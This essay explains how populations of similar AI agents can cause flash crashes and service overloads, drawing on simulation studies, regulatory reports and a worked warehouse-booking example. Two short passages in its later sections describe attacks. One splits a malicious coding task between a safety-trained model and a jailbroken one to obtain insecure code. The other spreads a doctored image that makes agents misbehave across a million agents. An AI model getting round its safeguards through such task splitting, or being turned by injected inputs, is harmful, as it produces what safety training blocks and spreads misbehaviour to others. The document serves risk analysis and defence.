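The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so it is worth 3/0.05, or 60. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60. If all six forecast 100, the price is about 98, so a shared wrong forecast nearly comes true. Agents earn more for accurate forecasts, but they don't know the formula or see one another's forecasts. The researchers counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's worth, for at least three periods. Bubbles formed in five of the six groups of people.

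When all six agents ran on one model, 14 of the 15 models tested either formed a bubble in every run or never did. The researchers then combined six different models in one market. In single-model markets, two of the six had always formed bubbles and the other four never had. The mixed market formed bubbles in about half of 50 runs with the same setup, so someone who knew exactly how each model behaved separately could not have predicted better than chance whether a given run would have one. In 12% of the runs, prices were calm for the first 25 periods and a bubble formed later.

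The models adapted to one another. Saxena and colleagues placed a single newer model among five agents running on Qwen3-14B, which always forms bubbles. When surrounded by copies of themselves, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini both forecast at or near 60. Among the Qwen agents, they started near 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini forecast cautiously, which reduced the price swings. Gemini-3-Flash began to forecast what the others would forecast, which made the bubbles sharper and earned it about two-thirds more than GPT-5 Mini (536 points a period against 320). A developer who selects agents by their earnings would have no reason to notice that the more profitable response made the market less stable.

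The experiment in *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) is closer to a real exchange than one in which the average of six forecasts sets the price. That formula makes forecasts self-fulfilling by design. In Ouyang and Sui's experiment, 20 agents running on one model, or 24 split equally between two, hold cash and shares and submit orders to an auction for 20 rounds. The share's fundamental value is always 14 units. Across the 14 models they used, agents tended to expect recent price rises to continue, and bubbles formed. Agents also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. Bubbles shrank when Ouyang and Sui added instructions that discouraged such habits and grew when the instructions encouraged them. They present such instructions as a tool for regulators. Because prompts affect bubbles, a prompt copied by many users is also a shared input.

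AI traders do not always find the right price, even without bubbles. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tests them in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both announce prices and trade when a buyer's price meets a seller's. Human traders in such experiments usually settle fairly quickly on the price that balances supply and demand. Markets of AI agents did worse, with large differences between families of models. This qualifies the finding that AI traders improve pricing, which came from a simulation where every agent received a signal of the asset's true value.

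### A simulated crash with hundreds of agents

Wang and Saxena ask how many similar agents a market can absorb. They first recorded what three models do with a position of 300 shares. The models were OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna (Luna), DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash (DeepSeek) and Google's gemini-3.5-flash (Gemini). Each model received 108 market descriptions, each three times. The descriptions combined nine recent price changes from −6% to +6%, three companies, a position that was either new or at a 3% loss, and either no news or one unsourced headline that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

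DeepSeek and Gemini sold on the headline in every case, and Luna in 77%. When they sold, they nearly always sold everything. Headlines about a chief executive's resignation or a cut in expected profits had a similar effect on the two models the researchers tried them on. Without a headline, the models differed. Luna did nothing. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and its position was at a loss. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was at a loss.

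Wang and Saxena also tested the models with four false reports that had moved real share prices in the past. Luna held its shares on three of them, and on two it usually explained that the news needed confirming. Gemini's results show that a model can look careful in such tests simply because it remembers a famous event. Given a false report from 2013 that named the US president of the time, it sold in only 28% of cases, and it recognised the episode in many of its replies. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", it sold in 96%.

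#### The market model

In the simulated market, traders buy and sell one asset, worth $100, for an hour in one-second steps. The price changes each second by the price impact coefficient times net orders, plus a little noise. The coefficient starts at $0.0004 per share and can rise fivefold when prices become volatile. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100 and sell when it is above.

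Each AI agent holds 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, because one widely used academic design took about that long to reach a decision. Agents start at different moments, so their decisions are spread over four minutes. To reduce the simulation's cost, agents buy and sell with the frequencies recorded in the first experiment instead of consulting the model each time. Wang and Saxena checked this shortcut by letting Luna decide live during the ten minutes after a headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as with the recorded frequencies.

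Ten minutes into the hour, one of three things happens:

- A false headline reaches almost every agent. On its own it moves the price by 0.1%.
- Someone outside the population sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowers the price by 2.6% if no AI agents are present.
- Someone outside sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, which lowers it by 9.2%, about as far as the Dow fell on 6 May 2010.

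The last two figures follow from the value traders' rule. Selling 220,000 shares in 300 seconds is about 733 a second, and value traders buy that many when the price is about $9.20 (733/80) below $100. Wang and Saxena call a fall of at least 5% a flash crash.

#### One headline, four hundred sellers

With 100 DeepSeek agents, the false headline caused a flash crash in only one run out of fifty. With 150 agents the share rose to 30%, and with 200 it reached 92%. With 300 or more agents, every run with each of the three models had a flash crash. The average fall with 400 agents was about 9.6%.

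Four hundred agents own 120,000 shares, the same number that the outside seller sold while lowering the price by only 2.6%. The agents lower the price more partly because they sell in four minutes instead of ten. But by the same arithmetic, selling 120,000 shares at an even pace over four minutes would lower the price by only about $6.25. The agents' orders arrive in lumps of 300 shares, and when several arrive within a few seconds, the price falls much further than that before value traders catch up.

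Luna's agents never trade on price changes alone, yet the headline crashed their market in every run with 300 or more agents. Hardly any of the crash can therefore come from agents selling because others sold. It is a correlated failure, in which the agents respond to the headline in the same way and the price impact of their trades causes the losses.

#### A fall that agents deepen

The outside sales cause the other kind of failure. The agents see no headline, only prices and their own losses. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fall deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%, and with 800 it deepened to 23.7%. DeepSeek agents sell when the price falls and they are losing money, so each round of sales leads more of them to sell. With 400 Gemini agents, the fall was only 10.8%, because some of them bought. Luna agents left it at 9.2%.

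The smaller sale, an ordinary event, set off the same loop. The 2.6% fall it caused became a flash crash in 94% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents. This result is less certain than the headline crash, since Wang and Saxena had only nine answers for each combination of price change, headline and position. When they resampled those answers to see how much chance mattered, the 94% figure ranged from 40% to 100%, while the 17.3% fall ranged only from 15.8% to 18.1%.

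When DeepSeek agents made decisions every 60 seconds, the same outside sale lowered the price by 35.9%, because the agents sold into the fall sooner. In this experiment, the slowness of today's AI agents was a partial safeguard, though engineers presumably want to make them faster.

### What diversity changed

Wang and Saxena repeated their runs with three kinds of diversity. In the table, the main columns give the share of runs with a flash crash, and the last two give the average deepest fall with 400 agents.

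| Population | Headline, 200 agents | Headline, 400 agents | Outside sale of 120,000 shares | Outside sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | – | – | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek only | 93% | 100% | 6.6% | 17.3% |
| Three models in equal parts | 92% | 100% | 4.9% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek with five personas | 4% | 100% | 7.9% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek, with a different decision interval for each agent | 0% | 13% | 5.4% | 13.3% |

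Mixing three companies' models barely reduced the selling caused by the headline, because all three models sell in response to it. The mixture did reduce the amplification of the outside sales, since a third of the agents now ran on Luna and ignored the price. The diversity of a mixture therefore depends on the event, as the same 400 agents reacted to the headline in much the same way but to a falling price in quite varied ways.

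Each persona was a sentence in the prompt that described the agent's owner as a buy-and-hold saver, a momentum trader, a value investor, a cautious retiree or a day trader. With 200 DeepSeek agents, adding personas reduced headline crashes from about nine in ten runs to one in twenty-five, because the savers and value investors mostly kept their shares. With 400 agents, enough still sold to crash the market in every run.

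The variety added by personas also introduced a harmful reaction among Luna agents, which was selling as prices fell. With its ordinary prompt, Luna never did this, so a population of 400 Luna agents did not change the effect of the outside sales. With personas, the momentum traders sold as prices fell. The larger outside sale then lowered the price by 12.7% instead of 9.2%, and the smaller one, which had never caused a flash crash with Luna, caused one in every run. With DeepSeek, personas made the fall milder after the large sale but worse after the small one.

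Giving each agent its own decision interval, chosen at random between one and ten minutes, worked best at preventing crashes. This spread the orders out, and a headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, though it did so in 97% of runs with 600. Splitting each sale into smaller orders had a similar but weaker effect. With four orders in place of one, the headline no longer crashed a market with 200 agents but always crashed one with 400. Varying the timing of orders therefore lets a market hold more agents before a headline crashes it, but the market still crashes once there are enough of them.

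That number depends on how much trading the market can absorb. In a simulated market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. Wang and Saxena note that this is about 1% of the more than 150,000 accounts with AI agents that the US broker Robinhood reported by September 2026. The comparison assumes that all 1,500 agents hold the same company's shares and follow the same model's decisions within minutes of each other. That seems unlikely today for a large company, but it is easier to imagine for a small company that many AI agents favour.

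### Halts, loss limits and stop-losses

Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for AI trading agents and found none that could stop trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Code was public for seven of the designs, and none of those seven enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. The researchers therefore added such controls to the simulation one at a time. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

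| Control | False headline | Outside sale of 120,000 shares | Outside sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Act on news only if another source confirms it | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Stop an agent's trading after a 3% loss, and cap its position | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze all agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange-style price band and pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
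| All the controls except the price band | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Checking the news stops agents from reacting to the false headline, but it doesn't prevent the failure that starts with outside sales, where the only input is the price. The check also has to work for most agents. When a second source wrongly confirmed the headline for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs.

Halting an agent after a 3% loss keeps it from amplifying the large sale, because it can no longer sell into the fall. The limit works less well against the headline, since agents sell before they have lost anything. Freezing orders after a sharp fall works against all three events. The freeze starts when the price drops within a minute by more than three times its usual one-minute variation, a rule simple enough to run without a language model.

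A stop-loss uses the same 3% threshold as a halt, but it sells the position. In 400 of 450 runs, stop-losses turned the event into a price collapse of more than 50%. When the simulated market is at its most volatile, selling 300 shares lowers the price by 60 cents, so five stop-losses triggered in the same second are enough for another 3% fall, which triggers more stop-losses. This is the deleveraging loop of August 2007 without the debt. For one investor in a large market, a stop-loss and a trading halt are both reasonable ways to limit a loss, and the choice between them matters this much only when a population of agents makes it.

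The exchange-style band did not pause trading in any of 300 headline runs, because agents sold over about four minutes, slowly enough for the band to follow the price down. The band did pause trading during the larger outside sale and reduced the fall, but the fall was still larger than without agents.

The freeze also interrupts trading on quiet days. It stopped 400 DeepSeek agents about 0.6 times in an ordinary hour and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because Gemini agents trade more. To test whether the freeze traps investors when bad news is true, Wang and Saxena lowered the asset's real value by 8%. Agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had held on. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

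All of these successes depend on the value traders, who always know what the asset is worth, never run out of money and never stop buying. Stopping the AI agents therefore removes sellers and leaves the buyers in place. On 6 May 2010, many of the firms that stopped trading were the ones that normally bought. Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026) build that behaviour into their model in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*. A language model suggests settings for four kinds of trader in advance but takes no part in the trading. Market makers cancel their quotes when volatility passes a limit, and this is the main way a fall grows. The closest Wang and Saxena came to this was halving the number of value traders. The freeze and loss limit still worked, but in none of the runs did the buyers have a freeze of their own.

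## How far the lessons carry to AI agents outside markets

Most AI agents do work other than trading, such as booking appointments, ordering supplies, answering messages and writing software, and usually nothing like a share price connects them. The case for expecting crashes among them too rests on analogy. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can do it, while copying a finished one costs very little, so *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that many agents will run on a small number of similar models. If those agents share a weakness, or all act on the same false information, they resemble the quantitative funds of August 2007. Agents from several developers will also use the same shops, websites and booking systems, where they will respond to one another as the algorithms did on 6 May 2010. Testing one agent alone would not reveal either problem.

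Each of these statements is plausible, but similarity between agents doesn't guarantee similar consequences. The funds of 2007 lost so much because their selling moved prices against them and because they had borrowed heavily. The comparison applies only where AI agents have an equivalent mechanism. A worked case makes it easier to see when they do.

### One booking service, two failures

Suppose one online service books deliveries for many warehouses, and each supplier has an AI agent that makes its bookings. In this example, with invented figures, one warehouse has ten delivery hours a day and can unload 130 lorries in each, so it has 1,300 places. Its 1,000 suppliers send one lorry each.

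Suppose 1,000 agents each request an hour for one lorry, and each of the ten available hours has room for 130 lorries. If every agent picks an hour at random, each hour gets about 100 requests, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, and rarely more than 130. Now suppose the agents are copies of one model and all read the same forecast, which correctly gives 8 a.m. as the quietest hour. All 1,000 request 8 a.m., so 130 succeed and 870 have to try again. If those 870 all choose the next quietest hour, 740 fail a second time. If this pattern continues, placing every lorry takes eight rounds and 4,360 requests, compared with about 1,000 when the agents choose at random.

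This is a correlated failure, and it can begin with much less likeness than that. If a share c of the agents follows the forecast and the rest choose at random, the expected number of requests for 8 a.m. is

1,000 × c + 100 × (1 − c) = 100 + 900 × c

The total passes 130 when c is above 3.3%, so about one agent in thirty is enough to fill the hour.

*The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) describes how the same thing could happen to an electricity grid. A power company can switch on its customers' car chargers and appliances overnight, when it expects demand to be lowest. This evens out demand if one company does it, but if every company chooses 2 a.m., a vast number of devices start at once and may destabilise the grid. British power suppliers already cope with a surge when viewers put the kettle on after a popular television programme. They can prepare for that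 surge by reading the TV schedule, but they have no such schedule for the decisions of rival companies' software.

The booking service can also fail through interaction. Suppose it can answer 1,000 requests a minute and normally receives 800. The suppliers' agents retry a failed request one minute later. The warehouses' customers have agents too, from a different developer, which keep an eye on expected deliveries and send an enquiry whenever a booking fails. Each enquiry is another request to the same service. If h is the number of new requests that follow each failure, then whenever the total is above 1,000,

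next total = 800 + h × (total − 1,000)

With only one of the two kinds of agent, h is 1, and with both it is 2 if a failed enquiry has the same effect as a failed booking. The table shows total requests per minute after a brief surge.

| Minute | One kind of agent, surge to 1,400 | Both kinds, surge to 1,150 | Both kinds, surge to 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 1,150 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,600 |
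| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 800 | 800 | 2,800 |
| 5 | 800 | 800 | 4,400 |

When both kinds of agent are present, a surge dies out below 1,200 requests and grows above that. An examiner who tested either kind alone, or tested both with a small surge, would find nothing wrong. In the last column, the service stays overloaded even though suppliers still make only 800 new requests a minute, which it could easily answer.

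One failure can also set off the other. If the 1,000 copies that want 8 a.m. all send their requests in the same minute, the total jumps to 1,800, and retries then add more requests.

Software engineers have simple remedies for both problems. A program can wait a random time before it retries, and wait longer after each failure. A service can also limit how many requests it accepts from each user. Random waiting works for the same reason that different decision intervals let Wang and Saxena's simulated market hold more agents before it crashed. But someone has to anticipate the need for these remedies, and each developer sees only its own agents.

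### What carries over from the crashes

The booking example relies on a shared resource that the agents can exhaust. In the two crashes it was other traders' willingness to buy, and here it is the service's capacity. Two booksellers on Amazon produced a real loop outside finance in 2011, when both used automatic rules to price the same biology textbook. Chiodo and Müller retell the story. One seller set its price at 0.9963 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, perhaps because it had no copy and planned to buy the cheaper one if anybody ordered. Each daily round of changes therefore multiplied the price by

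0.9963 × 1.270589 = 1.2659

At that rate a price doubles about every three days, and this one reached $23,698,655.93. The product of the two numbers acts like the growth factor in the earlier examples of response. If the second seller's mark-up had been below 0.37%, the price would have drifted down. The loop ended when one seller noticed and switched off its rule. Nobody seems to have been harmed, though people cite the case as a warning.

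The lesson about shared inputs also carries over, and those inputs can include model updates as well as news and prices. An update to a model reaches every agent that runs on it. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, warn that a flawed model or a corrupted data update could make many institutions fail at the same moment. They also mention a precedent without AI agents, in which a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers, and people had to repair each one by hand. To reduce this kind of risk, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends releasing updates gradually, so that problems appear before every copy has the update.

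Speed matters mainly because it determines whether a person can step in. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes speed as the distinguishing feature of flash crashes and predicts more instability wherever AI agents act quickly. Chiodo and Müller calculate that if the booksellers' pricing rules had run ten times a second, a $20 book would have passed $2 million within five seconds. A slow feedback loop can also escape notice. Chiodo and Müller give the example of model collapse, in which AI models trained on other models' output become less varied and less coherent with each generation. Researchers described the effect in 2024, when a great deal of AI-generated text was already online. However, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites preliminary work suggesting that the worry is exaggerated.

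The closest match with 2010 is probably the weakness of testing agents separately. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which researchers used two models to try to produce code with security holes. Claude 3 Opus was capable but had strict safety training, while a version of Llama 2 70B with its safeguards broken was less capable but more willing. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers split the task and gave each part to the more suitable model, they succeeded 43% of the time.

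The report's own experiment with news articles involves no feedback. An AI model repeatedly rewrote 100 articles in different styles and answered factual questions about them after each rewrite. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers each time. A tester who checked only one rewrite would have seen a small drop and might well have accepted it. The models in both experiments are old, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models would do, but the reason separate tests miss such effects still applies to newer models.

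### Where the comparison breaks down

A market links everyone who owns an asset through one price. When one fund sold in 2007, every fund with the same shares lost money at once, including those that did not trade. Most other settings have no such link. If a thousand agents all request the 8 a.m. slot at one warehouse, a supplier who uses a different warehouse is unaffected, unless the shared booking service fails. A failure among AI agents may therefore stay local more often than a failure among traders.

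The lack of a price also has a drawback, because a circuit breaker needs a number to trigger it, and a price is public, continuous and the same for everybody. A booking service could pause new requests when too many fail, but nobody has an equivalent number for agents that send emails or edit documents across thousands of companies. Investigators would also have fewer records to study afterwards. Kirilenko and colleagues could study 6 May 2010 because one exchange had recorded every trade. Chiodo and Müller point out that no comprehensive register lists which algorithms are running, so even the people who deploy one may not know which others it will interact with.

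Margin calls have no close counterpart among AI agents either. A leveraged fund that loses money must sell, but an agent that fails to book a delivery can usually wait. Its developer may have told it to retry at once or to meet a deadline, which can have some of the same effect as a margin call, but the developer can change that instruction, whereas a fund can't cancel its debts.

The comparison with markets makes recovery look too easy. Prices rebounded within half an hour in 2010 and partly rebounded on the Friday in 2007 because low prices attract buyers. In the booking example, failures lead to more requests, so the overload lasts until somebody intervenes. Damage outside markets can also be harder to undo. An exchange can cancel a trade made at one cent, but a company can't recall a confidential file that its agent has sent to strangers, and restoring a grid after a blackout takes work.

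#### Messages and reasoning

Trading algorithms influence one another through orders and prices. AI agents can also write to each other, which could make them safer. Agents trying to book the same hour could divide the available places among themselves, and a supplier's agent could tell a customer's agent that a booking is late, so that the customer's agent stops asking. Chiodo and Müller regard such communication as the natural next step after avoiding collisions, although agents must first recognise that another agent is there.

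Harmful behavior can also spread through messages between agents that share no resource. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites a study by Gu and colleagues of up to a million AI agents that could process images. A single doctored image made one agent misbehave, and that agent passed the image to others in routine exchanges. The number of rounds needed to reach the whole population grew only with the logarithm of its size. For example, if each affected agent passes the image to one new agent per round, a million agents are affected after about 20 rounds. The attack depends on how similar the agents are as well as on their interaction, because an image that works on one model may fail on another.

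An AI agent can also reason about other agents. A fund manager in 2007 could not see how many rivals held the same shares, but an AI agent might work out that a thousand copies of itself are reading the same forecast. Even so, if all thousand expect 8 a.m. to be crowded and choose 9 a.m., they will crowd 9 a.m. instead. To choose different times, identical agents need something that tells them apart, such as a random number or the supplier's name, or they need to exchange messages.

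Similarity can also help when agents have trouble cooperating. Khandani and Lo thought that funds could not keep a promise to borrow less, because each would gain by breaking it. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, also described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, populations made up of copies of one model faced a similar temptation over many rounds, and later generations could inherit the strategies that had done well. Copies of Claude cooperated 80% to 90% of the time throughout. Copies of GPT-4 began at about 70% and declined, while copies of Gemini were often below 60%. A homogeneous population can therefore be better or worse than people at sharing a resource, depending on the model, so a developer would have to test it. These results come from older models.

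### How researchers and authorities use the comparison

Chiodo and Müller carry the comparison furthest, treating the 2010 crash as a possible forerunner of similar events in energy grids, traffic, logistics and online platforms. They call their work an early concept paper and admit that they don't yet fully understand these events. Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They describe Navinder Sarao's false orders as a trigger of the crash, but the data give little support for a large effect. Their other financial example, Knight Capital's 2012 loss, came from faulty software inside one firm, so it offers little evidence of how programs built by different parties interact.

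Their proposed remedies are a register of important algorithms, licences for the people who build or deploy them, and automatic shut-offs. A calculation supports the idea that regulating only some systems would still achieve a great deal. N systems form N × (N − 1)/2 possible pairs. If regulators deal with 70% of the systems, the remaining 30% can collide only with each other, which leaves about 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the pairs. On these assumptions, the rules would deal with the other 91% of possible collisions.

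The calculation assumes that a pair is safe if one member is. That was true of the two booksellers, whose loop ended as soon as one of them stopped, but not of the share market on 6 May 2010. Many firms that posted prices there had automatic shut-offs, and their withdrawal left sellers with almost nobody to trade with. Counting pairs also misses groups of three or more that fail even though every pair within them is stable. A shut-off is safest for an agent that uses up a shared resource and riskiest for one that supplies it, so a licensing authority would have to know which kind it was licensing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that regulators require pauses in interactions between systems in safety-critical areas. Pausing every system avoids the problem of one side withdrawing, but stopping everything in a hospital or on a road may itself be dangerous.

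Financial authorities take the risk seriously but doubt that AI has created a new kind of danger. Cecchetti and colleagues list uniform models and speed among the features of AI that could spread trouble through the financial system. They worry that banks, funds and other institutions might begin to react as quickly as high-frequency traders do, so that a flash crash would affect far more of them. But they also note that flash crashes have so far done limited damage, because prices soon returned to their earlier levels and only a small number of institutions suffered. Uniformity is not new either, since risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and four suppliers provide more than half of all financial risk-management systems. Cecchetti and colleagues argue that the risks are "not inherent to AI" and come from choices about how to use it. They conclude, with qualifications,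 that existing tools can manage these risks.

Their reassurance is reasonable for finance but applies poorly outside it. The tools they have in mind include capital requirements, leverage limits, circuit breakers and emergency lending by central banks. Regulators built these over decades, partly in response to crashes, and nobody has built equivalents for booking services or office software. Even within finance, Cecchetti and colleagues note that the companies that develop AI models are outside the authority of financial regulators.

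The Bank of England reached a similar judgement. According to its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents "in a manner that would present systemic risk". The committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, added that the risk could rise quickly because firms intend to use more of both. It asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, then defended the Bank against a parliamentary committee's accusation that it was waiting to see what happens. Her letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), describes work with other countries' authorities on simulations that would show when AI trading agents behave alike and worsen a period of stress.

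The same meeting record contains a good argument for the sceptics, because its clearest example of similar positions unwinding in 2026 doesn't depend on AI agents. After war broke out in the Middle East, hedge funds closed positions in UK government bonds that many of them shared, cutting their net borrowing against those bonds by £19 billion, or 21%. The Bank of England found that hedge funds' selling amplified the rise in yields in some markets, including Britain's, but that markets absorbed the trading. A regulator worried about a repeat of August 2007 might reasonably focus more on hedge fund borrowing than on AI agents.

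Sceptics can also point to how little has gone wrong outside finance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* acknowledges that groups of advanced AI agents were still rare in early 2025, and that many of those in use were tightly controlled, as in automated warehouses. Mathematicians have shown that simple models of many learning agents can behave chaotically, but the paper found no sign of this in the most advanced AI systems. It also notes that newer developers have begun to build competitive models more cheaply, which could weaken the prediction that everyone will depend on a few similar models. And on almost every trading day, thousands of different algorithms interact without a crash, so interaction between unlike programs is usually harmless.

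These objections weaken alarming forecasts more than they weaken the case for precautions. A good record in small, controlled settings is weak evidence about large, open ones, and the booking example shows how a system can handle every surge up to a threshold and fail when one exceeds it. Cheaper models from more companies may also add less variety than they seem to, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. But the sceptics are right that we can't infer from the two financial crashes how likely such failures are elsewhere. The crashes show what to look for, and someone then has to measure it in each setting.

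### What developers test and what they would need to measure

AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe what they test before releasing a model and what they will do if it proves dangerous. In February 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* stated that AI systems are "developed and tested in isolation" and that, to its authors' knowledge, security tests of the most advanced models covered only individual systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their frameworks since then, so this may no longer be true. OpenAI's framework sets levels for what a model can do in areas such as cybersecurity. A model could stay below every such level and still take part in a retry loop, which requires no dangerous skill. To cover populations, a framework would need a threshold that depends on how many copies are running and a test that places the model among other developers'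 agents.

A test for correlated failure would give many agents the same inputs, some of them false, and prevent the agents from affecting each other. The tester would record how much more often than chance they took the same action and compare the result with what the shared resource can bear. For the warehouse, the tester would estimate the share of agents that follow the forecast and compare it with the limit of 3.3%. The test has to use several kinds of input, since the three models in Wang and Saxena's study reacted alike to a headline and differently to a falling price. It should also measure actions, because two agents may explain a decision in different words and still book the same hour.

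To check for interactive failure, a tester would run the agents together in a copy of the real service, cause a disturbance and count how many further actions each action sets off. If the average stays below one, the disturbance fades. The tester would have to repeat this with larger disturbances and different mixtures of agents, because the booking service passes when the surge is small or when only one kind of agent is present. If the agents learn from experience, the result may not last, because their responses change as they adapt to one another.

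Such tests are harder to run than tests of one model. A simulation detailed enough to be realistic may cost too much, while a simpler one may leave out the behaviour that matters. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests training smaller models to imitate the larger ones within a narrow task. Another shortcut is to use recorded decisions, as Wang and Saxena did. Rival developers would also have to let their agents interact before release. They may refuse for commercial reasons, so governments may have to arrange it.

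Breeden also mentions work on how agents' objectives might take account of public policy. In the warehouse example, this would mean instructing each agent to try to avoid delaying other suppliers. An agent with that instruction would still choose 8 a.m. if it believed the forecast, because it would expect the hour to be quiet. To avoid delaying others, it would also need to know how many were about to ask for the same slot, which is information the booking service has and the agents don't.
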